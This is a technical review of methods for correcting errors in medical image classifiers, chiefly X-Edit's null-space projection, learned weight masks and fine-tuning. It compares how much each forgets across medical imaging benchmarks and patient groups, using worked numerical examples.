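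Editing was applied to image classifiers later than to language models, and Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* why it does not transfer easily. Each word carries a lot of meaning, whereas neighbouring pixels contain mostly the same information. Many language models process each word using only the words before it, but a vision transformer can use every patch of an image to process every other patch. An earlier editing method for convolutional classifiers required the editor to specify where the unfamiliar object was in the image and which known object the classifier should treat it as.

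Yang and colleagues judge an edit by its reliability (whether it fixes the error), generalisation (whether it also fixes similar errors) and locality (whether it leaves predictions on unrelated images unchanged). The fix ratio measures reliability, and forgetting is a failure of locality. A medical correction also needs to generalise, because the maker wants it to help the next patient with a similar lesion.

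### Learning where to edit

To narrow the search for layers to edit, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned different groups of three neighbouring layers in a 12-layer vision transformer, using 100 photographs of volleyballs that it had misclassified as basketballs. Editing the small networks in layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between generalisation and locality. Editing the attention operations instead gave worse locality.

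A second network then picks weights within those three layers. It takes the misclassified image's features and outputs a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which rows or columns of weights to change. Training this network would normally require a large collection of real errors, so Yang and colleagues made artificial ones by pasting a small patch of one photograph onto another, which tends to shift the model's prediction. The network learned to pick weights that, after a few training steps, would restore the prediction for the intact photograph, with a penalty for picking more weights. To correct a real error, an editor computes the mask for that image and fine-tunes only the weights it marks.

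In tests by Yang and colleagues, the masks covered between 0.83% and 12.4% of the model's weights. Smaller masks improved locality but reduced generalisation. The choice of weights also mattered, since random masks did much worse than learned ones when they covered less than 1.65% of the model. The method needs no old images, so a maker who has deleted them can still use it. But it protects the old diagnoses only indirectly, by changing few weights, and it cannot detect whether one of those weights was essential to diagnosing a rare disease. Yang and colleagues designed it to correct one error at a time, although averaging the masks from two or three similar errors improved the results.

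Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, edit the network's attention instead. They found that attention influences a vision transformer's predictions more than the small networks do. Attention consists of several operations, called heads, that run in parallel. Their method, which the X-Edit paper calls RefineViT, identifies the heads most responsible for a wrong prediction and removes the features those heads contribute. It then learns a matrix that adjusts the image's features, to balance correcting the error against keeping predictions on unrelated images stable.

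Attention matters most to predictions, yet it was the worse place to edit. This could be because a part of the network that strongly influences one wrong prediction also strongly influences many correct ones.

### Finding the layers behind an error

X-Edit uses causal tracing, a technique from the language-model work, to choose which layers to edit. As Fang and colleagues describe it, researchers add random noise to the network's internal values, then restore the original values bit by bit and see how much of the original output returns. The layers that bring back the most when restored have the most influence on the output. When an image is misclassified, the original output is the wrong diagnosis, so tracing identifies the layers that produce the mistake.

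This is a sensible way to find where an error passes through the network, but those layers may not be the best or safest to change. Yang and colleagues cite work on language models in which locating a fact did not reliably predict where an edit would succeed, and they raise the possibility that facts are spread across the network. The cause of a missed melanoma could be spread out in the same way. A maker can use the trace to shortlist layers and try the edit at several of them.

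### Directions the anchors leave free

An edited layer multiplies a list of numbers, called an activation, by a weight matrix W. Each anchor image produces an activation at that layer. If these activations are the columns of a matrix K₀, the layer's outputs for the anchors are WK₀. Adding a change Δ to the weights makes the outputs (W + Δ)K₀, which equals WK₀ exactly when ΔK₀ = 0. A change that meets this condition lies in the null space of K₀ and doesn't affect the anchors' outputs, however large it is.

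To find such changes, Fang and colleagues multiply K₀ by its own transpose. K₀ has a column for every anchor, and language-model editors typically use 100,000 anchors, but K₀K₀ᵀ is a square table whose size depends only on the length of one activation. X-Edit can store this table of sums in place of the anchor images. K₀K₀ᵀ can replace K₀ because the two have the same null space. If a row of numbers x satisfies xK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, then multiplying by xᵀ shows that the squares of the entries of xK₀ sum to zero, so every entry must be zero.

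A standard calculation splits the table into perpendicular directions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is the sum, over all the anchors, of the squared length of their activations along that direction. If it is zero, no anchor uses the direction at all. Write the unused directions as the columns of a matrix U, and the projection matrix is:

P = UUᵀ

Multiplying any proposed change Δ by P removes the parts that would act on the anchors K₀ and keeps the rest, so ΔPK₀ = 0 for every Δ.

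### The update formula

The editor now looks for the change that minimises three costs together:

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The double bars with a 2 mean the sum of the squared entries. The first cost is the remaining error on the images to fix, the second is the size of the change, and the third is the disturbance to images that earlier edits fixed. Setting the gradient of the sum to zero gives:

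(ΔPK₁ − R)K₁ᵀP + ΔP + ΔPKₚKₚᵀP = 0

Collecting the terms that contain ΔP and dividing by the rest gives the change in one step:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K₁ | Activations of the misclassified images, one per column |
| V₁ | Outputs the layer should give for those images |
| R | V₁ − WK₁, the gap between the wanted and current outputs |
| P | The projection that removes directions the anchors use |
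| Kₚ | Activations of images that earlier edits fixed |
| I | The identity matrix, which comes from the cost on the size of the change |

The part before the bracket, RK₁ᵀP, directs the change at the error cases along the directions the anchors leave free. The bracket scales the change down, most strongly along directions that earlier edits rely on. The identity matrix also ensures that the inverse exists.

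The formula requires V₁, the numbers an inner layer should output, but a medical label such as "melanoma" does not specify them. Fang and colleagues find V₁ by gradient descent, adjusting the layer's output until the model ranks the wanted answer first. AlphaEdit therefore uses the formula in place of gradual training of the weights, but still needs a gradual search for V₁.

### A correction with two weights

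Suppose a layer has two weights, (2, −1), and one output, and a score above 2.1 means "diseased". The anchor is a healthy patient with activation (1, 0), who scores 2. The error case is a diseased patient with activation (1, 1), who scores 1 but should score 3. A third patient, who is healthy and is neither an anchor nor an error case, has activation (0.9, 0.4) and scores 1.4.

The edit must raise the output by 2. ROME's formula gives a weight change of 2 × (1, 1) ÷ 2 = (1, 1), which fixes the error but also raises the anchor's output from 2 to 3, causing a false alarm. The anchor depends only on the first weight, so the projection removes any change to that weight. The second weight must then supply the whole correction, so the change becomes (0, 2).

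| Change to the weights | Error case (diseased) | Anchor (healthy) | New patient (healthy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, wrong | 2, right | 1.4, right |
| Smallest change, (1, 1) | 3, right | 3, wrong | 2.7, wrong |
| Projected change, (0, 2) | 3, right | 2, right | 2.2, wrong |
| Projected, with the size penalty, (0, 1) | 2, wrong | 2, right | 1.8, right |

The projected change works as intended for the anchor. It also shifts the model's output for the new patient by 0.8, which is less than the 1.3 shift from the unprojected change but still enough to cause a false alarm.

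The last row uses the full formula, including the penalty on the size of the change. Balancing that penalty against the gap of 2 closes only half the gap, so the error case reaches only 2 and the model still misses the disease. The formula therefore does not guarantee that the edit fixes the targeted errors either. The shortfall shrinks as more errors call for the same change, because the penalty for leaving gaps then counts for more. With nine identical error cases, the second weight would rise by 1.8 and each case would reach 2.8. A small edit set of dissimilar errors benefits least. X-Edit nevertheless fixed most of its targeted errors in tests, so the size penalty is often mild enough in practice.

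### Protecting earlier corrections

Suppose the maker applied the full projected change, so the weights are (2, 1) and the first error case scores 3. The model then misclassifies a healthy patient with activation (0.8, 1), who scores 2.6 and should score 0.6. Without the term for earlier edits, the formula lowers the second weight by 1. The new case then scores 1.6, which corrects the error, but the first case falls to 2 and the model misses the disease again. With the term, the second weight falls by only 0.67. The new case scores 1.93 and the first scores 2.33, so the model classifies both correctly.

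The protection is only a penalty, though, and a third of the first correction was still lost. Further corrections in the same direction could undo the rest. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026), a method for language models, goes further by adding earlier edits to the table from which it computes the projection. In the two-weight example, this would leave no free direction, so the second correction would be impossible.

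They also prove that the penalty on disturbing earlier edits keeps the total change to the weights smaller over a series of edits, which helps explain why it preserves general abilities as well as the edits. The proof assumes that successive edits do not conflict. In a clinic they may well conflict, since a correction for missed melanomas raises melanoma scores and a later one for false alarms lowers them. The penalty also worked much less well when every edit used the last word of its prompt, which many prompts share, than when each used a distinct subject. X-Edit builds its table from the same summary token in every image, so its edits may overlap more than edits to separate facts do.

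### What the anchors say about new patients

Any activation is the sum of a linear combination of the anchors' activations and a part orthogonal to them. For the new patient, these are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.4). The projected change acts only on the orthogonal part, so the score moved by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The guarantee therefore also covers any other patient whose activation is a linear combination of the anchors' activations, but it doesn't protect the orthogonal part of an activation, even if the patient is healthy or of a common type.

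Liu, Zhou and colleagues answer that the anchor set stands in for the test set, and that larger anchor sets made the model more stable. This is good reason to expect the method to work on patients who resemble the anchors. But the argument is statistical, and a sample of 500 images may contain only two or three cases of a rare disease. If those cases don't cover the variety of the disease, the edit can still act on the features that distinguish the cases missing from the sample.

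Experiments on language models test how far protection extends beyond the sample. Suresh and Hariharan used AlphaEdit to edit 2,000 facts in Llama 3, then tested the model on facts about closely related subjects. The share on which it favoured the right answer fell from 89% to 69%. They conclude that AlphaEdit's protection against forgetting is "bounded rather than unconditional". A medical correction involves far fewer edits, so the size of this drop is a poor guide to X-Edit's effects, but the result shows that performance on related cases can decline even when the formula works as designed.

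For any image, labeled or not, a maker can calculate how much of the activation lies outside the span of the anchors' activations. Doing this for the retention set before an edit would show which diagnoses are most exposed, but not which ones the edit will harm, because even a large exposed part does no damage if the edit doesn't act on it.

### The patches change too

An edit can change even the anchors' diagnoses. X-Edit builds its table only from the summary token, the extra token that belongs to no image patch, but the edited layer applies the same weights to every token, including the 196 patch tokens. The projection therefore does not protect the patch tokens. In the next layer, attention mixes the altered patch tokens into the summary token, so an anchor's diagnosis can change even if its summary token passed through the edited layer unchanged.

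In the two-weight example, suppose one patch of the anchor image has activation (0.5, 0.6). The change (0, 2) moves that patch's output by 1.2. If attention in the next layer adds a quarter of that 1.2 to the summary token, and the model computes its score from that token, the anchor's score rises from 2 to 2.3 and the anchor becomes a false alarm. Suresh and Hariharan warn of the same kind of failure in language models, where an editor who targets the wrong token protects the wrong directions.

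In the last layer of a standard vision transformer, editing the small network can't affect the diagnosis through the patches. That network comes after the final round of attention, and the output layer typically reads only the summary token, as *APLA* (2025) describes it. An edit confined to that network would therefore keep the anchors' scores fixed, provided the projection is exact. But the last layer may be a poor place to make a correction. Yang and colleagues got their best balance from layers 8 to 10, and when they adapted ROME to the last small network of a vision transformer, it showed limited promise.

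Adding the patches to the table would close the gap in principle, but it would also raise the number of activations from 500 to 98,500, leaving few or no directions free.

### Directions that are almost unused

With real data, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused. X-Edit also applies a threshold. The anchors still use these directions slightly, so a change along them moves the anchors slightly.

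Suppose a second anchor has activation (1, 0.1). The two anchors together use both directions, but one direction has an eigenvalue of only 0.005, so the method treats it as free. Raising the error case by 2 along that direction takes a change of size 2.1, which moves one anchor down and the other up by about 0.1. In general, the sum of the anchors' squared movements at that layer is at most the threshold times the squared size of the change. The method therefore still limits the total disturbance, but it no longer guarantees that the anchors stay where they were.

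*FedAlphaEdit* (2026) makes the same point about AlphaEdit, whose preservation guarantee holds only for an exact null space, while a finite sample gives an approximate one. Liu, Liu and Li measured the effect in Llama 3, where the anchors' table typically has no zero eigenvalues, so every direction AlphaEdit treats as free is only approximately free. The anchors' outputs changed after editing, often by more than under MEMIT, and the change grew over a series of edits.

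X-Edit should have an advantage over these language models because it uses so few anchors. In ViT-B/16, a common size of vision transformer, the second matrix of each small network takes 3,072 activations as input. If X-Edit edits that matrix, 500 summary tokens can use at most 500 directions, which leaves at least 2,572 exactly free. A maker could set the threshold close to zero and accept only those free directions. The edited layer would then produce the same output as before for the anchors' summary tokens, though not for their patches.

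Editing several layers weakens this protection again, because the maker computes each layer's table from the original model. An edit to an early layer somewhat changes the anchors' activations at the next edited layer, but the projection there still protects the old activations. Recomputing the later table after each edit would fix this, but the maker would have to keep the anchor images.

### Less room with every anchor

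A larger anchor set protects more patients, but each anchor that points in a new direction leaves the editor one fewer direction in which to change the weights. In the two-weight example, if the new patient, (0.9, 0.4), becomes a second anchor, the anchors span the whole plane. P is then zero, so the error case stays at 1.

A penalty on anchor movement can succeed where the projection fails. If the editor drops the projection and the size penalty and instead minimizes the sum of squares of the two anchors' movements and the remaining error, as in MEMIT, the best change is about (−0.28, 2.06). The error case then scores 2.77, the first anchor 1.72 and the second 1.97, all on the correct side of 2.1. Both anchors moved, but their diagnoses stayed correct. Holding every anchor's output fixed is stricter than keeping every diagnosis correct, and it can rule out a change that would correct the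 error.

BetaEdit combines the two by keeping the projection and restoring a penalty on any movement of the anchors that the projection fails to prevent. The strength of the penalty needs tuning, since Liu, Liu and Li found that a weak one let the remaining movement ruin the model and a very strong one blocked the edits.

The error cases make the shortage worse because misclassified images tend to resemble correctly classified images of another diagnosis. An edit can act only on the part of an error case's activation that lies outside the span of the anchors' activations. Suppose the error case had activation (1, 0.1), nearly the same as the original anchor's (1, 0), and its score had to rise by 1. The projected change would be (0, 10), which would move the score of the patient at (0.9, 0.4) by 4 points. With the size penalty, the second weight would rise by just 0.1 and the error case's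 score by 0.01, so the edit would do little harm but would leave the error almost uncorrected.

The skin classifier from earlier is probably in this position. Its 22 hardest-to-correct melanomas score below hundreds of harmless moles, and the anchor set contains 250 benign lesions from the same dermatoscope. Before editing, the maker can calculate how much of each missed cancer's activation lies outside the span of the anchors' activations at each candidate layer. If that part is close to zero at every layer, no projected edit will separate the melanomas from the moles without a very large change, and rehearsal is the better choice.

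If there is enough room, the maker can apply the edit and then run all 800 anchor images through the whole model again. Any change in their final scores must come from the patches, the threshold or the interaction between layers, and the size of the change shows how much those gaps matter for this correction. A maker who kept only the table of sums can't run this check without the images.

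## How much is forgotten in published tests

In most published tests of forgetting in medical imaging, a model learns new diseases or is moved to a new hospital. The X-Edit tests are closer to a clinical correction, because Liu and colleagues trained vision transformers and then corrected their misclassifications. Forgetting ranged from none to more than half of the test cases, and it depended on the dataset at least as much as on the method.

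### Six corrections compared

Four of the test sets come from MedMNIST, a public collection of medical images. They contain images of blood cells and skin lesions, CT scans of abdominal organs, and photographs of the retina. The other two come from a collection of liver scans and concern fibrosis, a scarring of the liver that doctors grade from stage 1 to stage 4. The model classifies patients by whether they have reached stage 4 in one set and by whether they have passed stage 1 in the other.

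Each cell below gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points, then the number of errors fixed out of the number in the edit set. "Learned masks" is the method of Yang and colleagues, which fine-tunes only the weights that a second network selects.

| Test set (test cases) | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Learned masks | X-Edit | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (3,421) | −0.94 (14/14) | −1.02 (14/14) | −3.27 (12/14) | −0.36 (14/14) | +0.29 (14/14) |
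| Skin lesions (2,005) | −4.04 (93/93) | −3.84 (93/93) | −28.38 (77/93) | −1.00 (92/93) | −0.30 (93/93) |
| CT organs (17,778) | −0.03 (3/3) | −0.06 (3/3) | +0.06 (3/3) | +0.23 (3/3) | +0.03 (3/3) |
| Retina (400) | −3.50 (38/38) | −4.00 (38/38) | −9.25 (27/38) | −0.50 (38/38) | +1.50 (38/38) |
| Liver, stage 4 or not (141) | −29.79 (11/11) | −31.21 (11/11) | −33.33 (6/11) | −5.68 (11/11) | −11.35 (10/11) |
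| Liver, past stage 1 or not (141) | −56.74 (8/8) | −56.03 (8/8) | 0.00 (1/8) | −4.25 (8/8) | −1.42 (4/8) |

(Liu and colleagues print the retraining result for blood cells as a loss of 0.29, but they also give it a drop per edit of zero, which fits only a gain.)

Each liver test has 141 cases, so fine-tuning's loss of 56.74 points on the stage 1 task means 80 fewer cases classified correctly, and X-Edit's loss of 4.25 points means six fewer. On blood cells, fine-tuning classified about 32 fewer of 3,421 images correctly, and X-Edit about 12 fewer. On skin lesions, fine-tuning classified 81 fewer of 2,005 images correctly, and X-Edit 20 fewer. These are net figures, so the number of cases that went from right to wrong may be higher.

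A model that loses 56.74 points can be right on at most 43.26% of cases afterwards, which is worse than guessing at random between this task's two possible answers. Perhaps most of the eight errors were of the same kind, and ten passes through them taught the model to give nearly every patient the same answer, the less common one. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues don't break the result down by stage.

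Full retraining is not an upper bound on what editing could achieve, though the paper calls it one. On the stage 4 task, retraining lost 11.35 points, or 16 patients, while X-Edit lost 5.68 points, or eight, and also fixed the one error that retraining missed. On the stage 1 task, retraining lost less than X-Edit but fixed only half of the errors. The liver collection is small, and a network retrained on little data can turn out better or worse by chance.

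X-Edit did far less damage than fine-tuning in the four tests where fine-tuning did the most, but in five of the six tests the model was less accurate on new patients after X-Edit's corrections than before. The errors and the test images came from the same source, so test accuracy should have risen if the corrections had also helped similar patients. It rose only in the CT organ test, by 0.23 points. A maker might accept a small drop in accuracy to miss fewer cancers, but Liu and colleagues don't report which diagnoses got better or worse.

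### What the X-Edit comparison leaves out

The errors came from a validation set, a part of the original data that Liu and colleagues kept out of training. A maker more often has to correct errors from a new scanner or a rare variant of a disease. Images from a new scanner may use more of the directions that the anchors leave free, which would make the errors easier to fix. But every other patient's images from that scanner would use those directions too, so the edit could also change those patients' diagnoses.

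The comparison may have been unfair to the methods that X-Edit outperformed. Liu and colleagues also tested the plain penalty on changing the weights, and its accuracy losses matched those of unprotected fine-tuning to the second decimal place on all six test sets, which suggests the penalty was too weak to have any effect. The paper doesn't report the strength used for this penalty or for EWC. The fine-tuning methods also ran for ten passes through the edit set, even if they had fixed every error after two. The extra passes could have caused more forgetting, since a single extra step in the two-weight example was enough to lose the old diagnosis.

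X-Edit uses 500 correctly classified training images, while plain fine-tuning used none. The most important missing comparison is rehearsal, which would mix the same 500 images into the fine-tuning. This would show how much of X-Edit's advantage comes from its formula and how much from having old images.

Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals either, and these would be wide for the liver tests. If X-Edit's loss of six cases came from six patients whose classifications went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a rough 95% interval for the loss would run from about 1 to 8 percentage points. If 12 went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, the net loss would be the same, but the interval would run from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 10.

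The balance between fixing and forgetting also depends on the settings. On a separate set of colon tissue images, editing more layers or searching longer for the outputs those layers should produce fixed more errors but lost more accuracy. X-Edit's formula has a term that protects earlier edits, and Liu and colleagues recommend the method for long-term clinical use. But they report only the final result for each edit set, not how accuracy changes from one edit to the next.

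### A move to another hospital

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, measured the effect of a real change of hospital. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on X-rays from one of three US hospitals: Stanford Health Care, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 images from another hospital and tested it on images from both.

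| Trained at | Retrained on | AUC at the new hospital | AUC at the original hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

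The average gain at the new hospital was 0.075, while the average loss at the original one was 0.176 and the largest loss was 0.268. The gain was larger than the loss for only one pair, the NIH model retrained on Beth Israel images, whose score at Beth Israel had started at 0.645. The Stanford model was already good at the NIH, so it had little to gain. It improved there by 0.012, the only one of the 12 changes that was not statistically significant by the paper's test, but lost 0.221 at Stanford.

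All six retrained models did worse at their original hospital than a model that had never trained there. For example, the Stanford model scored 0.632 on Stanford images after retraining on NIH images, while a model trained only on NIH images scored 0.727. The two scores should have been close if retraining had only replaced what the model learned from one hospital with what it learned from the other. The extra loss probably comes from overfitting, because 5,000 images are a narrow sample of a hospital's full collection.

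Wu, Wu and colleagues changed all the weights, ran a fixed number of steps, didn't adjust the settings for each hospital and used no protection against forgetting. Their figures therefore show how much a model can forget in routine retraining. It would probably forget much less if its maker mixed in old images, as Gupta and colleagues found when they trained a mammogram model on both of their collections at once.

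### Correction after correction

A maker who corrects a model every few months needs to know whether small losses add up. The longest published series of medical edits are on models that work with language. Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, applied up to 200 successive edits to models that answer written questions about medical images. They compared four editing methods. Two of these, LoRA and BalancEdit, fixed at least 95% of the targeted errors when they made only one edit at a time. LoRA trains small adapters throughout the language part of the model. BalancEdit keeps the original weights, stores each edit separately, and applies it only when a new case's features are close enough to those of an edited case.

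For one of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B, they report results at four points in the series:

| | Method | 1 edit | 50 edits | 100 edits | 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted errors fixed | LoRA | 100% | 86% | 68% | 57% |
| | BalancEdit | 100% | 76% | 69% | 67% |
| Correct answers kept: same question, unrelated images | LoRA | 62% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| | BalancEdit | 64% | 56% | 42% | 34% |
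| Correct answers kept: other questions about the same image or disease | LoRA | 81% | 68% | 46% | 7% |
| | BalancEdit | 76% | 67% | 60% | 55% |

LoRA's fall to 7% was similar to its results on other models. After 200 edits with LoRA, all four medical models that Zhu and colleagues tested kept between 3% and 11% of their correct answers to other questions. But a classifier answers the same question about every image, so the rows for unrelated images are a closer parallel. On unrelated images, nearly all of LoRA's forgetting came with the first edit, while BalancEdit's forgetting increased steadily. A chest X-ray classifier that scores many findings at once is somewhere between these two cases, since each finding works like a separate question about the same image.

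BalancEdit can store similar edits together in one copy of a layer. When Zhu and colleagues let it do this freely, the share of 200 errors that it fixed fell from 93% to 47%. They found that the edits interfered with each other because, in about half of the pairs that shared a copy, the gradients had a negative inner product. The same can happen in a classifier.

In one of their examples, an edit with BalancEdit taught a larger model to recognise consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material) on an X-ray it had misread. Three months later the patient's lungs were healthy. The original model read the new X-ray correctly, but the edited model still reported consolidation. A corrected classifier could make the same mistake, because two X-rays of one patient look much more alike than X-rays of two patients with the same disease.

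None of the four methods uses a null-space projection, but AlphaEdit, from which X-Edit takes its formula, does. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEdit to edit medical facts in three general-purpose, text-only language models. After 100 successive edits, accuracy on the medical questions in a standard multiple-choice benchmark had fallen by 28.3% for Qwen-7B, 9.5% for LLaMA-8B and 9.3% for LLaMA-3B. These are probably percentage points, since the paper's tables report losses that way. On non-medical questions, the two LLaMA models lost only about 3%, so most of the damage was to knowledge related to the edits.

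The loss also seems to speed up as edits accumulate. In LLaMA-3B, the effect of 20 edits on medical question accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 1.6, depending on the kind of text Chen, Luo and colleagues inserted. The loss was 1.4 to 3.3 points after 50 edits and about 9 after 100. The projection clearly slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With MEMIT, which has no projection, accuracy fell by 37 to 41 points after 50 edits, to near 25%, the score for guessing among four answers.

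The size of these losses probably doesn't carry over to image classifiers. X-Edit fixed 92 errors in the skin classifier with a loss of one point, far less than Qwen-7B lost. One likely reason is that X-Edit uses a much smaller anchor set, which leaves more directions completely free. A maker would also usually correct dozens of errors in one batch, so 100 separate corrections could take decades. The pattern is more likely to carry over, with later edits doing more damage than earlier ones and the worst damage close to the edited cases. If so, a maker can't assume that the tenth correction will be as harmless as the first.

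### Adding diseases, sites and kinds of scan

Most other evidence comes from benchmarks in which a model learns several tasks in turn. An early one for disease classification was LifeLonger, from 2022. More recent ones start from large pretrained networks. Wu, Xu and colleagues, in *Conservative-Radical Complementary Learning*, compared 15 methods at MICCAI 2025, a conference on medical image computing. Their own method, CRCL, is the forerunner of Bi-CRCL. Each model learned new diagnoses in four rounds and then had to choose among all of them, without knowing which round an image belonged to. Plain fine-tuning finished below 18% on all four image collections. These are the final accuracies of five of the other methods:

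| Method | Colon tissue | Blood cells | Skin lesions | Four mixed datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCIL: frozen network, nearest class average | 85.4% | 79.8% | 38.3% | 50.6% |
| SSIAT: adapters, with an estimate of how features shift | 66.3% | 84.6% | 42.0% | 25.8% |
| MOS: merged adapters | 87.6% | 87.4% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| ACL: stored old images | 85.2% | 82.3% | 57.7% | 65.4% |
| CRCL: fast and slow adapters | 97.6% | 96.0% | 61.3% | 66.5% |

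SimpleCIL doesn't train the network on medical images. It averages the image features for each diagnosis and assigns a new image to the nearest average. It still scored almost twice as high as SSIAT on the mixed datasets. SSIAT did better than SimpleCIL on blood cells, so a maker who tested only on those would have picked SSIAT, which did badly elsewhere. ACL, the only method in the table that stores old images, beat every other method except CRCL by more than ten points on both skin lesions and the mixed datasets.

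CRCL's performance depends heavily on one penalty, which keeps the features of its fast adapters close to those of its slow adapters. Without the penalty, its final accuracy on skin lesions fell from 61.3% to 40.7%, lower than MOS's.

The MGTIL benchmark in *Forging a Dynamic Memory* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is easier in one way, because the model is given the dataset each image comes from and chooses only among that dataset's diagnoses. One part of MGTIL has nine datasets of X-rays, tissue slides and retinal photographs. After plain fine-tuning on all nine in sequence, average accuracy was 70.8% when the datasets were grouped by type of image and 58.6% when they were in alphabetical order. Averaging the old and new weights gave 75.2% and 65.9% in the same two orders. Their own method, which rehearses on images retrieved from published papers, was much less sensitive to the order,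 at 82.1% and 81.2%.

MGTIL also includes six harder datasets, and its results on them show why low forgetting isn't enough. With the datasets in alphabetical order, plain fine-tuning had a backward transfer of −15.1 points and a final accuracy of 61.0%. LwF, a distillation method, improved backward transfer to −8.3 points, but its final accuracy was lower, at 51.5%. It forgot less partly because it had learned less. iCaRL, which stores old images, did better on both measures, with a backward transfer of −3.1 points and a final accuracy of 65.9%.

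Training on a new kind of scan can cause even larger losses. *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026) reports on a network already trained on kidney CT and brain MRI scans. Full fine-tuning on another kind of image lowered its accuracy on kidney CT from 99.05% to 26.67% and on brain MRI from 90.93% to 32.53%. Freezing the network and training only small added parts preserved its accuracy on both, because the original weights did not change. Full fine-tuning was 4.27 points more accurate than this method on the new images. The frozen design suits this case because software can easily distinguish a CT scan from an MRI scan and select the matching parts. It would not suit the skin classifier, which receives some images with no record of which dermatoscope was used.

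Losses were much smaller in *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026), where four sites trained a chest X-ray model together by sharing weights but not images. Without protection, the model's AUC on the original group of findings fell by nearly 10 points out of 100 as it learned new groups. EWC cut the loss to about 4 points, and adding rehearsal on stored summaries of features cut it to about 2. The site with the most unusual mix of cases gained the most from this protection.

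### Why the figures can't be ranked together

Comparing losses across these tests is not a reliable way to choose a method. EWC cut the loss by more than half in the chest X-ray model but barely reduced it in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The penalty strength, the kind of update and the number of new images all differed, so the two results provide little evidence about which other methods EWC would beat.

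Telling the model which dataset an image comes from can affect the results more than the choice of method. Plain fine-tuning finished below 18% in the MICCAI comparison and at around 60% or 70% in MGTIL. The datasets differ, but much of the gap probably arises because the model had to choose among all the diagnoses it had learned in the MICCAI comparison, and only among those in one dataset in MGTIL. A model choosing among all diagnoses tends to favor the newest, because training has just raised their scores. Limiting the choice to one dataset prevents it from picking newer diagnoses from other datasets. A clinical correction partly resembles both benchmarks, since the model chooses among all diagnoses, as in the MICCAI comparison, but training on a few dozen errors shifts the scores much less than training on a whole round of new diseases.

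AUC and accuracy are also on different scales, so a drop in one can't be compared directly with a drop in the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the pneumothorax model that fell from 0.878 to 0.610 lost 71% of its advantage over guessing. The same calculation can't be made from the 58-point drop in accuracy on brain MRI alone, because the chance level for accuracy depends on the number of diagnoses and how common each one is.

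Even when two papers both report losses in accuracy points, they may measure them from different baselines. Liu and colleagues measure from the trained model's accuracy just before the correction. Backward transfer in MGTIL measures the change from the accuracy on each dataset just after the model learned it. The MICCAI paper reports final accuracy and average accuracy over the rounds, so its results don't show how much of a low score is forgetting and how much is a failure to learn.

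Comparisons within one test are more reliable, especially when a method is compared with plain fine-tuning on the same images in the same order. X-Edit lost about a quarter as much as fine-tuning on skin lesions and about a thirteenth as much on the stage 1 liver task. A maker can use such results to decide which methods to try, but not to predict how much forgetting a correction will cause in its own model.

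### Which patients lose most

*BiasPruner* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy losses across groups of patients. It used 16,012 skin photographs covering 114 diagnoses, labelled by skin type from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). One network learned all the diagnoses at once, and another learned them in six rounds by plain fine-tuning. Accuracy was low throughout because there were so many diagnoses.

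| Skin type | All at once | In six rounds | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 26.9% | 18.7% | 30% |
| II | 30.4% | 26.1% | 14% |
| III | 33.5% | 29.9% | 11% |
| IV | 30.9% | 25.4% | 18% |
| V | 36.5% | 21.4% | 41% |
| VI | 24.5% | 19.2% | 22% |

Patients with skin type V, the second darkest, lost the most accuracy, followed by those with the lightest skin. The darkest skin type had the lowest accuracy when the network learned everything at once, but it lost less than either of these groups. So a maker can't find the patients most at risk by looking for the group for which the old version was least accurate. The figures are rough, because only a tenth of the photographs were used for testing and some skin types are much rarer than others. Training on everything at once was also a weak reference point, since several methods that learned in rounds were more accurate.

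A more controlled experiment shows one way an update can harm patients unevenly. Bayasi and colleagues trained a network to tell two skin diagnoses apart, using equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients for each. They then used EWC to train it on two more diagnoses, once with the groups balanced again and once after removing images so that skin tone partly predicted the diagnosis. With a weak EWC penalty, accuracy on the original two diagnoses was 67.3% after the balanced update and 46.7% after the unbalanced one. A stronger penalty reduced the difference to 12.7 points. They saw a similar pattern with patients' age in another skin collection and with sex in chest X-rays.

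A small edit set can easily be unbalanced in this way. If the clinics that bought the new dermatoscope treat mostly light-skinned patients, nearly all of the 36 missed cancers will be on light skin. A correction could then teach the skin classifier to associate light skin with cancer, which would cause false alarms in some patients and missed cancers in others. Varying the skin tones in the anchor set should help, as long as the set includes both cancers and benign lesions on dark skin.

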